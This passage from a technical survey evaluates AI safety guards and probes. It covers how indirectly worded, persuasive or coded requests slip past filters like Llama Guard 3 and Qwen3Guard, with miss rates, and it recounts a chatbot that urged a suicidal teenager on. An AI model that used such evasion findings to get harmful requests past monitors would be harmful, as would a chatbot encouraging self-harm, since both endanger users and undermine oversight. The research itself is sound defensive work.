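Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested probes more broadly in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 15 models, 38 ways of reading the models' internal states, and 2,248 reworded prompts, of which 536 were harmless. For each model, they set every monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, then compared how many harmful prompts each caught.

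The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the model's state at the end of the request. A linear probe at that point, trained on 2,000 examples per class, did as well as the refusals, but so did an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples. The probe clearly outperformed the classifier only on harmful requests framed persuasively.

Latent Guard did better, at 44%, when it read the state just before the model began its reply. But at that point its score closely followed whether that particular model was about to refuse, even among requests that the other models refused equally often. Such a monitor gives good early warning of a refusal but is a poor independent check, because it misses the same requests the model does. Mishra and colleagues think Karne's explanation, that explicitness drives both refusals and flags, fits the earlier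 reading point well. At the later point, they attribute the shared misses to the monitor reading the model's decision about whether to refuse.

### Steering a guard toward bluntness

Flag rates that rise with explicitness don't prove that the guard responds to explicitness itself. To test for a causal link, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal state while leaving the text alone. For half the requests, the experiment measured the average change in that state from the indirect version to the blunt one. It then added the change to the guard's state as it read indirect requests from the other half, using only those that Gemma answers:

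h′ = h + α × s × e,

where h is the internal state at one token, e is the direction of the average change, s is the average distance between the two versions, and α is the strength of the push. At α = 1, the push is as large as the average difference between an indirect request and its blunt version.

| Direction of the push | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
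| The same, with the guard's harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The random pushes had almost no effect, so the guard was not flagging requests merely because something had disturbed its state. The result for harmless requests is the most informative, because Karne learned that direction from 450 ordinary, harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, and it still made the guard flag nearly every request.

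Karne calls the results consistent with the explanation rather than proof of it. The results come from one guard and one kind of intervention. Removing a single harm direction also does not remove all information about harm, since models may spread that information over several directions.

Another limit is that only requests that were already harmful received a push. Qwen3Guard flagged only 1.4% of harmless prompts in their original wording and 0.6% in indirect wording, so plain wording alone rarely triggers it. Bluntness seems to strengthen other evidence of harm. That would still explain why the guard misses softly worded requests, where the other evidence alone doesn't reach the threshold.

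### Keywords as a rival explanation

Vocabulary could explain much of this. Plainer requests usually contain more words typical of harmful text, so a filter that only counted such words would also flag the plainest versions most often. Karne's three levels cannot separate the two explanations, because vocabulary and directness change together.

The evidence that detectors rely on keywords is strongest for activation probes. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed from the prompts. The paper interprets this as a sign that the probes were counting keywords. However, a probe left with no useful information should still score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that when a harmful prompt was compared with a harmless one, the probe rated the harmless one as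 more harmful over 90% of the time, so it still had a strong signal for telling them apart but ranked them in the wrong order.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined separate parts of the reliance on wording. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and got at least 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same collections. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts not used in training, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5%. A much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases came close to the probes' accuracy on the familiar collections, usually scoring over 95%.

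Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent and kept the grammar. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained an alarming word.

On the same kind of test, text guards seem to rely less on keywords than the probes do. At Karne's thresholds, the four guards flagged between 0% and 4% of 250 harmless prompts containing an alarming word. Stricter thresholds could explain some of the difference from the probes. The steering result is also evidence against a purely keyword-based explanation, since a direction learned from harmless requests contains no harmful vocabulary.

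Even for probes, the evidence is mixed. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes which score a text as it arrives often misflag harmless biology because of its terminology. Yet these probes reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% on text in a character-level cipher, which hides the usual words. The models had been trained on the cipher, so they may have decoded the words internally, where the probes could still detect them. A clean test would compare requests that use the same vocabulary and differ only in how openly they state their aim.

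### Training a guard on every level

If a guard has learned to associate harm with plain wording, training it on better examples might correct this. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Each training run also included harmless prompts from WildChat. After each run, Karne reset the threshold to restore the 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts.

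In the results below, recall is measured on the 105 test requests that Gemma answers when they are worded indirectly. The two false-alarm columns cover harmless requests worded indirectly and harmless requests that contain an alarming word. The last column gives average recall on 24 harmful test sets that Karne did not use for training.

| Training examples | Recall | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, alarming word | Recall, other sets |
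|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original wording, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Both at all levels, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
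| Both at all levels, plus matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on the original wordings improved the guard moderately but introduced a new fault, as it flagged 13.7% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Such words were rare in this run's harmless prompts, so the guard learned to treat the words themselves as signs of a violation.

Adding the harmful rewrites almost eliminated the misses, partly because the guard began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Only the harmful examples had been worded indirectly. If 10,000 requests were all phrased indirectly and 100 of them were harmful, then at the rates in the table this guard would catch 98 of the harmful requests and wrongly flag about 1,590 harmless ones.

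Karne corrected this by rewriting harmless requests the same way, so that every level of explicitness appeared under both labels. In the same example, the resulting guard would catch 89 harmful requests and raise about 110 false alarms. The guard learns the right label for each version, unlike in Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training.

Changing the threshold alone could not have produced this gain. The original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the test requests even at a 10% false-positive rate, while the trained guard caught 81% at 0.5%.

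Karne's experiments show that adding hard negatives to a guard's training data can lower its recall. Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and they are a standard way to reduce false alarms. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Many of these approach a harmful subject in indirect language, which people also use when they try to talk a model into something. A guard that had seen no indirect harmful examples learned to treat this style as safe, and its recall fell to 4%. When the training data already included both kinds of rewrites, recall held up on the test requests but fell from 36% to under 4% on unseen persuasive requests.

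Lenin and colleagues had the same problem with a filter that checks answers. They relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful answers to match. The false-positive rate halved, but recall dropped by 17 percentage points because the filter had begun to classify whole topics as safe.

Karne's last run used matched negatives, harmless requests with an alarming word in them, rewritten at all three levels. It also used distillation, which here means penalising the guard for moving away from its original verdicts on harmless text. For each harmless example, the loss was

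loss = −log p(correct label) + Σ sₖ × (log sₖ − log tₖ),

where sₖ is the probability that the trained guard gives to verdict k and tₖ is the probability that the original guard gave to it. The sum is zero when the two agree. This roughly halved the false alarms on alarming words, from 9.4% to 4.8%, and left recall on the test requests about the same. Recall on unseen persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%, still well above the original guard's 8%.

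Matched negatives cannot replace ordinary ones. In a run where every harmless example contained an alarming word, the guard gave very high scores to between 7% and 11% of everyday prompts. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold had to rise to 0.9995, and recall fell to 40%.

The training also worked on Llama Guard 3. Training on harmful rewrites alone raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but also made it flag 38% of indirect harmless requests. Training on both harmful and harmless rewrites gave 91% recall and reduced those false alarms to 1.3%. Alarming words still caused more false alarms than they did for Qwen3Guard, at a rate of 30% before the last run and 13% after it.

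The same language model wrote the rewrites for training and testing, so some of the recall may reflect familiarity with its style. Lenin and colleagues found a similar problem with an early version of their training data, in which different language models wrote the safe and unsafe answers to each prompt. Their filter's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, while its score on six public benchmarks barely changed. They attributed part of this gap to the filter having learned to tell the writers apart. In Karne's study, the gains on the 24 other test sets show that the guard learned more than a writer's style, but the gain there for rewrites under both labels was 11 points, much smaller than the 65-point gain on the test requests.

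### Harmful purposes in instructions to robots

A task that is harmless in itself can become harmful because of its purpose. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested this with simulated household robots. The robots ran on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and have no way to refuse.

The study used five kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and attached 51 harmful reasons to them. Each reason had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, and was paired with a harmless reason of similar length as a control. The tasks stayed the same throughout. One robot model, π0.5, completed the tasks in 95% to 97% of runs, whatever the reason. Another, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in all 560 runs that included any reason, harmful or not, apparently because its training had not prepared it for the extra sentence.

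| Reason given | Judged harmful by people | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by WildGuard | Flagged by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless control | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, indirect | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, direct | 96% | 33% | 0% | 2% |
| Harmful, blunt | 100% | 92% | 98% | 94% |

Most of the indirect instructions were clear enough for people to recognise their harmful purpose. The guards' policies evidently covered these harms, because they flagged nearly all the blunt versions. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a written policy, but it still flagged at most 2% of the indirect instructions.

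However, the gap between 82% and 6% overstates the difference in ability, because the guards used thresholds from ordinary chat and flagged none of the controls, while the people judged 10% of the controls to be harmful. Karne and Balaji also reset the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions, which allows a fairer comparison. At the threshold where WildGuard flagged seven of the 71, it also flagged five of the 51 controls, about the same false alarm rate as the people's. At that setting, only 13% of the runs with an indirect harmful reason ended with the task done and no flag. Since π0.5 completed about 95% of these runs, WildGuard must have flagged between 82% and 87% of them, roughly as many as the people recognised.

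The other guards did worse. At the same setting, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the runs and Qwen3Guard missed 33%, but Qwen3Guard also flagged 13 of the 51 controls. At false-positive rates of 1% to 3%, which an operator would be more likely to accept, between 50% and 90% of the runs got past every guard. With only 71 harmless instructions to set a threshold on, one or two unusual ones can shift these figures a lot.

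Vocabulary may be a factor here too. A classifier that used only word counts and was trained on the study's own instructions separated indirect harmful reasons from the controls with an AUROC of 0.97. The guards had no such training, so their lower scores do not prove they were worse at using the available clues.

### What a soft request means for an output filter

The guards in both explicitness experiments checked only the user's text. An indirect request can still get an explicit answer, which an output filter might catch without inferring what the user meant. In the bank example, a filter that blocks the phrase "buy X" will stop the answer "Buy X" however indirectly the user asked.

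No published study appears to have varied how explicitly a request states its aim and then run an output filter on the answers. Karne has already collected most of the data such a study would need, and other researchers can ask for the sampled answers. Gemma answered some requests only when they were worded more softly. The automatic graders found harm in the answers to 86% of these requests, which suggests that an output filter would have had something to catch. But the graders could compare the answers with the original request, whereas a filter would have only the softer version, or no request if it reads the answer alone.

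The filter might also be worse at judging answers than requests. Lenin and colleagues built one small guard for requests and another for answers, then compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100. On WildGuard's test collection, the request guard scored 95.9, while the answer guard scored 71.9 and missed 30% of the harmful answers. On the two other collections that label both requests and answers, the answer guard trailed by only two to four points.

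Soft wording that misleads a prompt filter could also mislead a filter that reads the whole exchange. Before Lenin and colleagues corrected their answer guard, it relied mostly on the prompt. Given a safe and a harmful answer to the same request, it flagged both in 46% of pairs, and in 40% it flagged neither, which let the harmful answer through. A guard that relies this heavily on the prompt would probably pass a harmful answer to a request that sounded innocent.

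The answer may also be as indirect as the request. *AERIC* (2026) tested guards on two collections of answers whose harm often depends on context or comes from subtly bad advice. WildGuard had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.68 on the two collections. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores an answer while the model is writing it, had 0.68 and 0.82, and ShieldGemma 9B did no better than guessing on either. These scores are much lower than most of those for indirect requests. But the collections don't include a plain version of each answer, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the harm being implicit.

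## Labelled collections of implied hate and harm

The largest collections of implied violations come from research on hate speech. Researchers used to gather hateful posts by searching social media for slurs and swearwords, so a classifier could do well by spotting the same words. In two widely used Twitter collections built that way, about 70% and 74% of the hateful posts contain an expletive. In 2021 and 2022, two teams published collections with very few such words, and much later work relies on them. These collections contain standalone posts and statements rather than prompts or chatbot answers.

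### Latent Hatred

For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) started with 4.7 million tweets posted between 2015 and 2017, taken from the timelines of the three most-followed US hate group accounts for each of eight ideologies. They kept tweets that contained words typical of an ideology, then removed those that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained a listed slur or swearword. Only 3.2% of the hateful tweets in the finished collection contain an expletive.

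Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. Trained research assistants then sorted the 4,909 implicit tweets into categories and rejected about 15% of them as not hateful. Because some categories were rare, the team added tweets that a classifier had picked out, along with posts from two older collections. They acknowledge that tweets a classifier can find may be easier than average. The final set contained 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets.

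| Category | Share | What the tweets convey |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 24.2% | White people are the real victims of racism |
| Incitement | 20.0% | A hate group or its ideology deserves support |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 17.9% | A group is prone to crime, terrorism or some other fault |
| Inferiority | 13.6% | One group is worth less than another |
| Irony | 12.6% | A group deserves contempt, conveyed through sarcasm or a joke |
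| Threats and intimidation | 10.5% | A group should come to harm or lose its rights |
| Other | 1.2% | – |

Annotators also wrote down what each of these tweets implies, in a fixed form that names a group and says what that group is or does. In one example from *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2022), a tweet praises a selfie for being "so white", and an annotator explained it as meaning that minorities are worth less than white people. ElSherief and colleagues' own table lists 22,584 tweets in the whole collection, while *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives 22,056.

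### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to correct another fault in the older collections, where most posts that mention a minority group are hateful. In one, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic, so a classifier can score well by flagging every mention. ToxiGen has 274,186 statements about 13 groups, split roughly equally between toxic and harmless for each group.

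The language model GPT-3 wrote the statements. For each group, the team collected 20 to 50 harmless example sentences, starting from news articles and blogs, and a similar set of toxic ones, starting from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 some of these examples and kept the similar sentences it produced. For 14,174 of the statements, they also steered GPT-3 toward toxic sentences that a toxicity classifier would rate as harmless, or harmless sentences that it would rate as toxic.

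Each statement gets its label from the examples that prompted it rather than from a human reader. This saves labelling work but leaves some labels wrong. Human annotators who checked a difficult subset judged 94.5% of the statements labelled toxic to be hate speech.

Hartvigsen and colleagues count a statement as implicit if it contains no profanity or slur, and 98.2% of ToxiGen qualifies. This definition is much broader than implicature. A sentence saying that a group was bred for sport and is good for little else contains no slur but states its prejudice outright. Latent Hatred likewise counts a call to end all non-white immigration as implicit. In the bank example, such sentences are like "X is where your savings should go" rather than the pension remark. A high score on either collection therefore shows that a classifier does not depend on slurs, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier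 can infer what a writer left unsaid.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Early classifiers detected implied hate much better in the collection they were trained on than in others. BERT, a small language model, scored 78 on Latent Hatred after being trained on it with a 2022 method called ImpCon, but between 55 and 60 on three other collections. These scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

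In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They attached a small classifier to each model and trained the two together on Latent Hatred. NV-Embed, the largest model with 7 billion parameters, performed best on datasets it had not been trained on.

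| Test collection | ImpCon (2022) | NV-Embed (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 78.4 | 81.2 |
| Social Bias Frames (Reddit and Twitter posts) | 54.6 | 77.0 |
| DynaHate (posts written to fool a classifier) | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| ToxiGen | 59.6 | 84.8 |

Nearly all the improvement was in transfer to other collections. The score on Latent Hatred itself rose by about three points, while scores on the other three collections rose by 13 to 25. The choice of training collection still matters. After training on Social Bias Frames, E5, the smallest of the embedding models, scored 87 on that collection but only 59 on Latent Hatred.

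F1 scores do not show the balance between misses and false alarms. On Latent Hatred, NV-Embed caught 80% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. After training on ToxiGen, it caught 88% of that dataset's toxic statements and again wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. This false-positive rate is far above the 1% that Karne used for guard models, and recall would be lower at a threshold strict enough to reach 1%.

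The classifier reliably recognised calls to deport immigrants, which are common in Latent Hatred. When it was confident but wrong, it tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people, and to pass hateful ones about the American far right.

### Guard models and general language models

Specialised classifiers have an advantage over deployed filters because they train on the collection's own labels. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, tested two guard models without such training: the smallest Llama Guard 3 and a guard based on the language model BLOOMZ. They then tried to improve the results with an approach like Latent Guard's, comparing a guard's internal state on each new text with its average states on labelled hateful and harmless texts from the same collection:

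label = the class c for which cos(h, μ_c) is largest,

where h is the guard's internal state for the new text, μ_c is the average for class c, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Collection | Type of hate | Llama Guard, own verdict | Llama Guard, averages | BLOOMZ guard, own verdict | BLOOMZ guard, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
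| HateXplain | Explicit | 64.0 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| OLID | Explicit | 46.4 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Latent Hatred | Implicit | 52.7 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| Social Bias Frames | Implicit | 52.1 | 70.3 | 44.2 | 54.5 |

The BLOOMZ guard did clearly worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. Llama Guard did badly on both, and its lowest score was on OLID, a collection of explicit insults. Differences in policy probably explain part of this, since Llama Guard's rules may allow insults that OLID's labellers counted as offensive.

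The averages improved every score, so the guards' internal states contained useful information that their verdicts did not reflect. But the averages came from each collection's own training examples, so they also gave the classifier that collection's definition of hate. An ordinary BERT model about a tenth of Llama Guard's size scored 74 on Latent Hatred after training on it. For implied hate, relevant examples seem to matter more than size, at least among small models.

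Proskurina and colleagues also compared four of the common categories in Latent Hatred, using BERT and a similarly small model. Incitement was the hardest to classify. Models trained on other collections classified only 40% to 58% of it correctly and often missed appeals worded as encouragement, such as a tweet telling readers that white Alabama was counting on them.

General language models can also flag too many harmless posts. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on Latent Hatred without giving it any examples. It caught 76% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 34% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of real posts were hateful, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

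Adding eight random labelled tweets to the prompt hardly helped. Kim and Lee then chose eight tweets for each case that were about the same group or had similar wording. Recall rose slightly to 78%, and the false-positive rate fell to 23%. With these examples, the model correctly passed a tweet reporting that Hindus and Sikhs in Afghanistan feel discriminated against. It also passed a tweet whose author has "even less sympathy for refugees now", classifying it as a personal opinion, although the labellers had called it hateful. Many moderation policies would allow that opinion, so the model may have applied a different rule from the labellers rather than misunderstood the tweet.

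### Sensitivity to the group named

Many false alarms come from the mere mention of a minority. Cheremetiev and colleagues tested their NV-Embed classifier on the insult that a group is stupid, and varied the group. The hate score was 0.69 for Jews, 0.65 for Black people, 0.53 for white people, and 0.41 with "they" in place of a named group.

Ren and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind. They replaced the group named in implicitly hateful sentences with other groups and had a language model estimate how likely each version was to be hateful. For sentences from Latent Hatred, the variance of GPT-3.5's estimates averaged between 0.11 and 0.12, or a standard deviation of about a third of the 0-to-1 scale.

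Some of that variation may be correct. A hint that relies on a stereotype about one group can lose its meaning when it names another, because readers lack the background knowledge to complete it. Ren and colleagues treat all the versions as equivalent. Their remedy, a longer prompt, cut the variance almost to zero, but that prompt included an instruction to keep the estimates within 0.02 of each other, so the result shows that the model followed the instruction. Ren and colleagues did not measure whether its verdicts became more accurate.

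### How far readers agree

All three crowdworkers gave the same label to only 45.6% of the tweets considered for Latent Hatred. Two of the three agreed on another 49.7%, and the rest had no majority. Where there was a majority, an average labeller therefore matched it on about 83% of tweets:

(45.6 + 49.7 × 2/3) / 95.3 ≈ 0.83.

NV-Embed matched the majority label on 84% of tweets, and the best embedding model matched it on 85%. The comparison with individual workers is rough, because the workers chose between three labels and each vote helped to decide the majority, while the classifiers chose between two. But it suggests that classifiers now agree with the majority about as often as an individual worker does. Further gains on this collection could come from interpreting the tweets more accurately, or merely from learning the workers' labelling habits.

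Training and discussion did not eliminate the disagreement. The research assistants who sorted the implicit tweets had worked through seven practice rounds together. ElSherief and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The assistants reached 0.61 before the main work and 0.55 halfway through it. Given how common each category was, two assistants chose the same label roughly two times in three.

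Some of the labels also look wrong. Cheremetiev and colleagues read the tweets that their classifiers had confidently flagged as hateful but the dataset labelled as not hateful, and found several that were obviously hateful. Scoring against these labels counts the classifier's correct answers as errors.

### Coded language and dog whistles

A dog whistle is coded language in a public message, meant for people who know the code. ElSherief and colleagues note that extremist groups have used coded language to mobilise supporters in a way they can deny.

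Some examples in Latent Hatred can't be understood without knowing the movement behind them. NV-Embed missed a hateful tweet about the collapse of the "alt-lite" and the vindication of the "alt-right", names for two factions of the American far right. Cheremetiev and colleagues attribute this and similar misses to a lack of background knowledge. *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* supplies such knowledge by attaching background descriptions to each tweet before classifying it.

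Labelled collections probably contain too few dog whistles, because a good one sounds innocent to the crowdworkers who label the data. If they label it as harmless, a classifier trained on their labels learns to let it through, and a classifier that recognises it scores lower when tested against those labels. Labellers who belong to the intended audience, or who have studied it, could catch more dog whistles, but they are harder to find.

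Code words also change. The tweets in Latent Hatred end in 2017, before Twitter banned many of the accounts, so a classifier trained on them learns the vocabulary of that period. A group can replace a code word as soon as it suspects that moderators have noticed it. The moderators then have to discover the new word and retrain the classifier. If they use an LLM judge, they can add the word to its written policy instead of retraining, but if the word is also common in ordinary speech, the judge must still distinguish the coded use from the ordinary one.

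Researchers could measure how quickly a filter becomes outdated by training a classifier on posts up to a certain date and then measuring its recall on posts from each later month. None of the studies of these collections ran that test.

### Taiwanese slang and rhetorical questions

Local usage can work like a code even when nobody intends it to. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on prompts taken from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from post titles on the gossip board of PTT, a popular Taiwanese discussion site. A word that means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places. Taiwanese writers also mix in words from Hokkien, another Chinese language, using characters chosen for their sound.

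Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts in the test, or 44%, and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. About 69% of the missed prompts used a type of rhetorical question common on the gossip board, in which the writer appears to ask for information but is expressing contempt, for instance by wondering how many years a minority will take to die out. A guard that processes only the literal meaning of such a question will not flag it. Almost half of the unsafe prompts in the whole collection came from that board, so many of the misses would be such questions anyway, but probably fewer than 69%.

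Qwen3Guard, by contrast, wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts in its strict setting, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe. Of these, 18 were about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Chu and colleagues regard this as ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan, though it is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

They then trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 of their prompts. Its recall rose from 56% to 94%, and its false-positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. A run with only 1,078 prompts reached 98% recall, with a 1.7% false-positive rate. An operator may therefore be able to fix a local blind spot by labelling a modest number of prompts.

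These figures probably overstate the trained guard's performance, because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of real user prompts, the trained guard's F1 score was 65, compared with 54 for the original. To build the pool, Chu and colleagues used two commercial moderation services to choose which prompts people would review, and drew their safe examples from prompts with low scores. If both services missed a subtly implied violation, the test could label it safe and count a guard as correct for allowing it.

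### Harmful jokes in English and Arabic

Jokes are a good test of inference because many leave the main point unsaid. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,000 written jokes in English and 1,000 in Arabic. Seven annotators each labelled every joke as safe or harmful, and the harmful ones as explicit or implicit. In one implicit joke, a man compares his wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The joke never mentions violence, so the reader has to infer that he has buried her.

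The researchers asked a range of language models whether each joke was harmful. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy, recall and joke counts the researchers reported.

| Model | Language | Recall, implicit | Recall, explicit | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | English | 87.9% | 90.4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Arabic | 71.9% | 85.6% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 65.3% | 57.3% | 1% |
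| Gemini 3 Pro | Arabic | 47.8% | 69.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 82.8% | 95.7% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Arabic | 55.1% | 77.2% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 30.5% | 46.6% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 41.6% | 56.7% | 23% |
| ALLaM-7B | English | 88.0% | 98.6% | 44% |
| ALLaM-7B | Arabic | 92.0% | 98.3% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 caught implicit jokes almost as often as explicit ones in English, but in Arabic the gap was 14 points. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may have a smaller gap.

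ALLaM, a model made for Arabic, has the highest recall on implicit Arabic jokes, but it also flags three quarters of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Pro flags almost no safe jokes, so its low recall may reflect a more permissive standard of harm rather than a failure to detect the implied meaning. With a lower threshold, it might catch many more harmful jokes.

The difference between languages is harder to interpret because the two sets of jokes may not be equally difficult. The English jokes rely heavily on puns, while the Arabic ones come from a different comic tradition and several dialects. The annotation guideline also defines harmful jokes broadly, as those with a sexual, violent, racial or religious theme that could cause discomfort. A model can therefore label a joke correctly by recognising its theme, without working out whether the joke demeans anyone.

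Sharshar and colleagues ran the same test on jokes in images. GPT-5.2 detected 88.5% of the explicit English jokes but only 49.7% of the implicit ones, although it had performed almost equally well on both kinds in English text.

### Harm that depends on the conversation

Sometimes no single message states the harm. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh et al., 2025) describes a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming a close attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. He had told it that he wanted to leave this world to be with it. When he later asked what it would think if he came home right now, the chatbot, playing a fictional character, urged him to do so. Neither the question nor the reply mentions death, so a filter that received only those two messages would have had little evidence of the risk.

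Park and colleagues tested filters on answers from DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues in which the harm mostly depends on context. For example, a chatbot may overlook a danger the user has mentioned or agree with an abusive remark. Llama Guard 3 (AUROC 0.59) and HateBERT, an older hate-speech classifier (AUROC 0.51), both performed close to guessing.

Their own method, GAUGE, uses the chatbot's internal predictions rather than its finished text. At each step of an answer, the chatbot assigns a probability to every possible next word. GAUGE takes the log-probabilities of words from a fixed list of emotional vocabulary and averages them over the answer. It then compares the result with a pattern learned from labelled dialogues:

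score = cos(λ, z),

where z is the list of averages for this answer and λ is the pattern that distinguishes harmful dialogues from safe ones. This adds only 2% to 3% to the running time, but it requires access to the chatbot's probabilities.

GAUGE reached an AUROC of 0.67, which is better than the other filters, but it still rates a safe dialogue as more harmful than a harmful one in about a third of comparisons. Park and colleagues also tested it on 299 prompts that are unsuitable for children. Llama Guard 3 missed 97% of them and GAUGE missed 6%. The test included no harmless prompts, so it does not measure how often GAUGE would block those too.

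False alarms are likely because a sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" can share its emotional vocabulary with a harmful one, which Park and colleagues list as a weakness. The fixed word list also omits slang and emojis, which teenagers use a lot. Because GAUGE averages over one answer, it does not measure how a conversation changes from one turn to the next. The experiment therefore tested harm that depends on context, but not the escalation that can develop over weeks.

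### Old posts and new chatbot answers

Latent Hatred and ToxiGen have been public since 2021 and 2022, so newer models' training data may include the texts and their labels. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of either collection in the published training details of their embedding models, but such details are rarely complete. Memorisation does not seem to have helped Qwen2.5-7B much, since it flagged a third of the harmless tweets. Many of the jokes in *Harm or Humor* also come from public websites, but their labels are new.

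A more serious limitation is that tweets differ from chatbot answers. The tweets in Latent Hatred average about 20 tokens and come without the message they respond to, so they cannot test whether an exchange classifier makes good use of the question. They were written by members and followers of hate groups, whereas a chatbot usually writes in a polite, helpful tone that may make the same implication harder to notice.

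GPT-3 wrote the statements in ToxiGen by imitating forum posts. Hartvigsen and colleagues suspected that readers judge machines and people by different standards, so they asked annotators how harmful each statement would be if an AI had written it and if a person had. Researchers also use ToxiGen to test filters for human speech. For example, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) used it to audit moderation on the streaming site Twitch.

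In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers missed implied toxicity in language models' answers far more often than these collections suggested. They also found that training the classifiers on such answers helped.

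## Trials of LLM judges that reason before deciding

Unlike the classifiers tested on these collections, an LLM judge can write out the inference that a hint requires before it gives a verdict. Take the pension remark again, under a bank policy that forbids both open and implied recommendations. A judge that handles it well goes through four steps:

1. It finds the relevant rule, which forbids recommendations but allows plain facts about companies.
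2. It states what the answer conveys, which is that X is a sound choice for the user's savings.
3. It compares that meaning with the rule and finds that the reply favours one share, which goes beyond plain fact.
4. It gives a verdict, usually with a short reason.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, write this process as

verdict = g(h(x), s),

where x is the text, h(x) is the judge's estimate of what the text is about and how serious it is, s is the policy, and g applies the policy to that estimate. A judge that takes the pension remark for small talk has made a mistake in h. A judge can also recognise the recommendation and still pass it, because its training treats share tips as harmless whatever the bank's policy says. That is a mistake in g, and better understanding of hints would not correct it.

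### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. It is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these judges with general models on three tests. In the first, each model received several policies at once and got a text right only if it applied every policy correctly. The other two tests use public collections, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and one of real user prompts.

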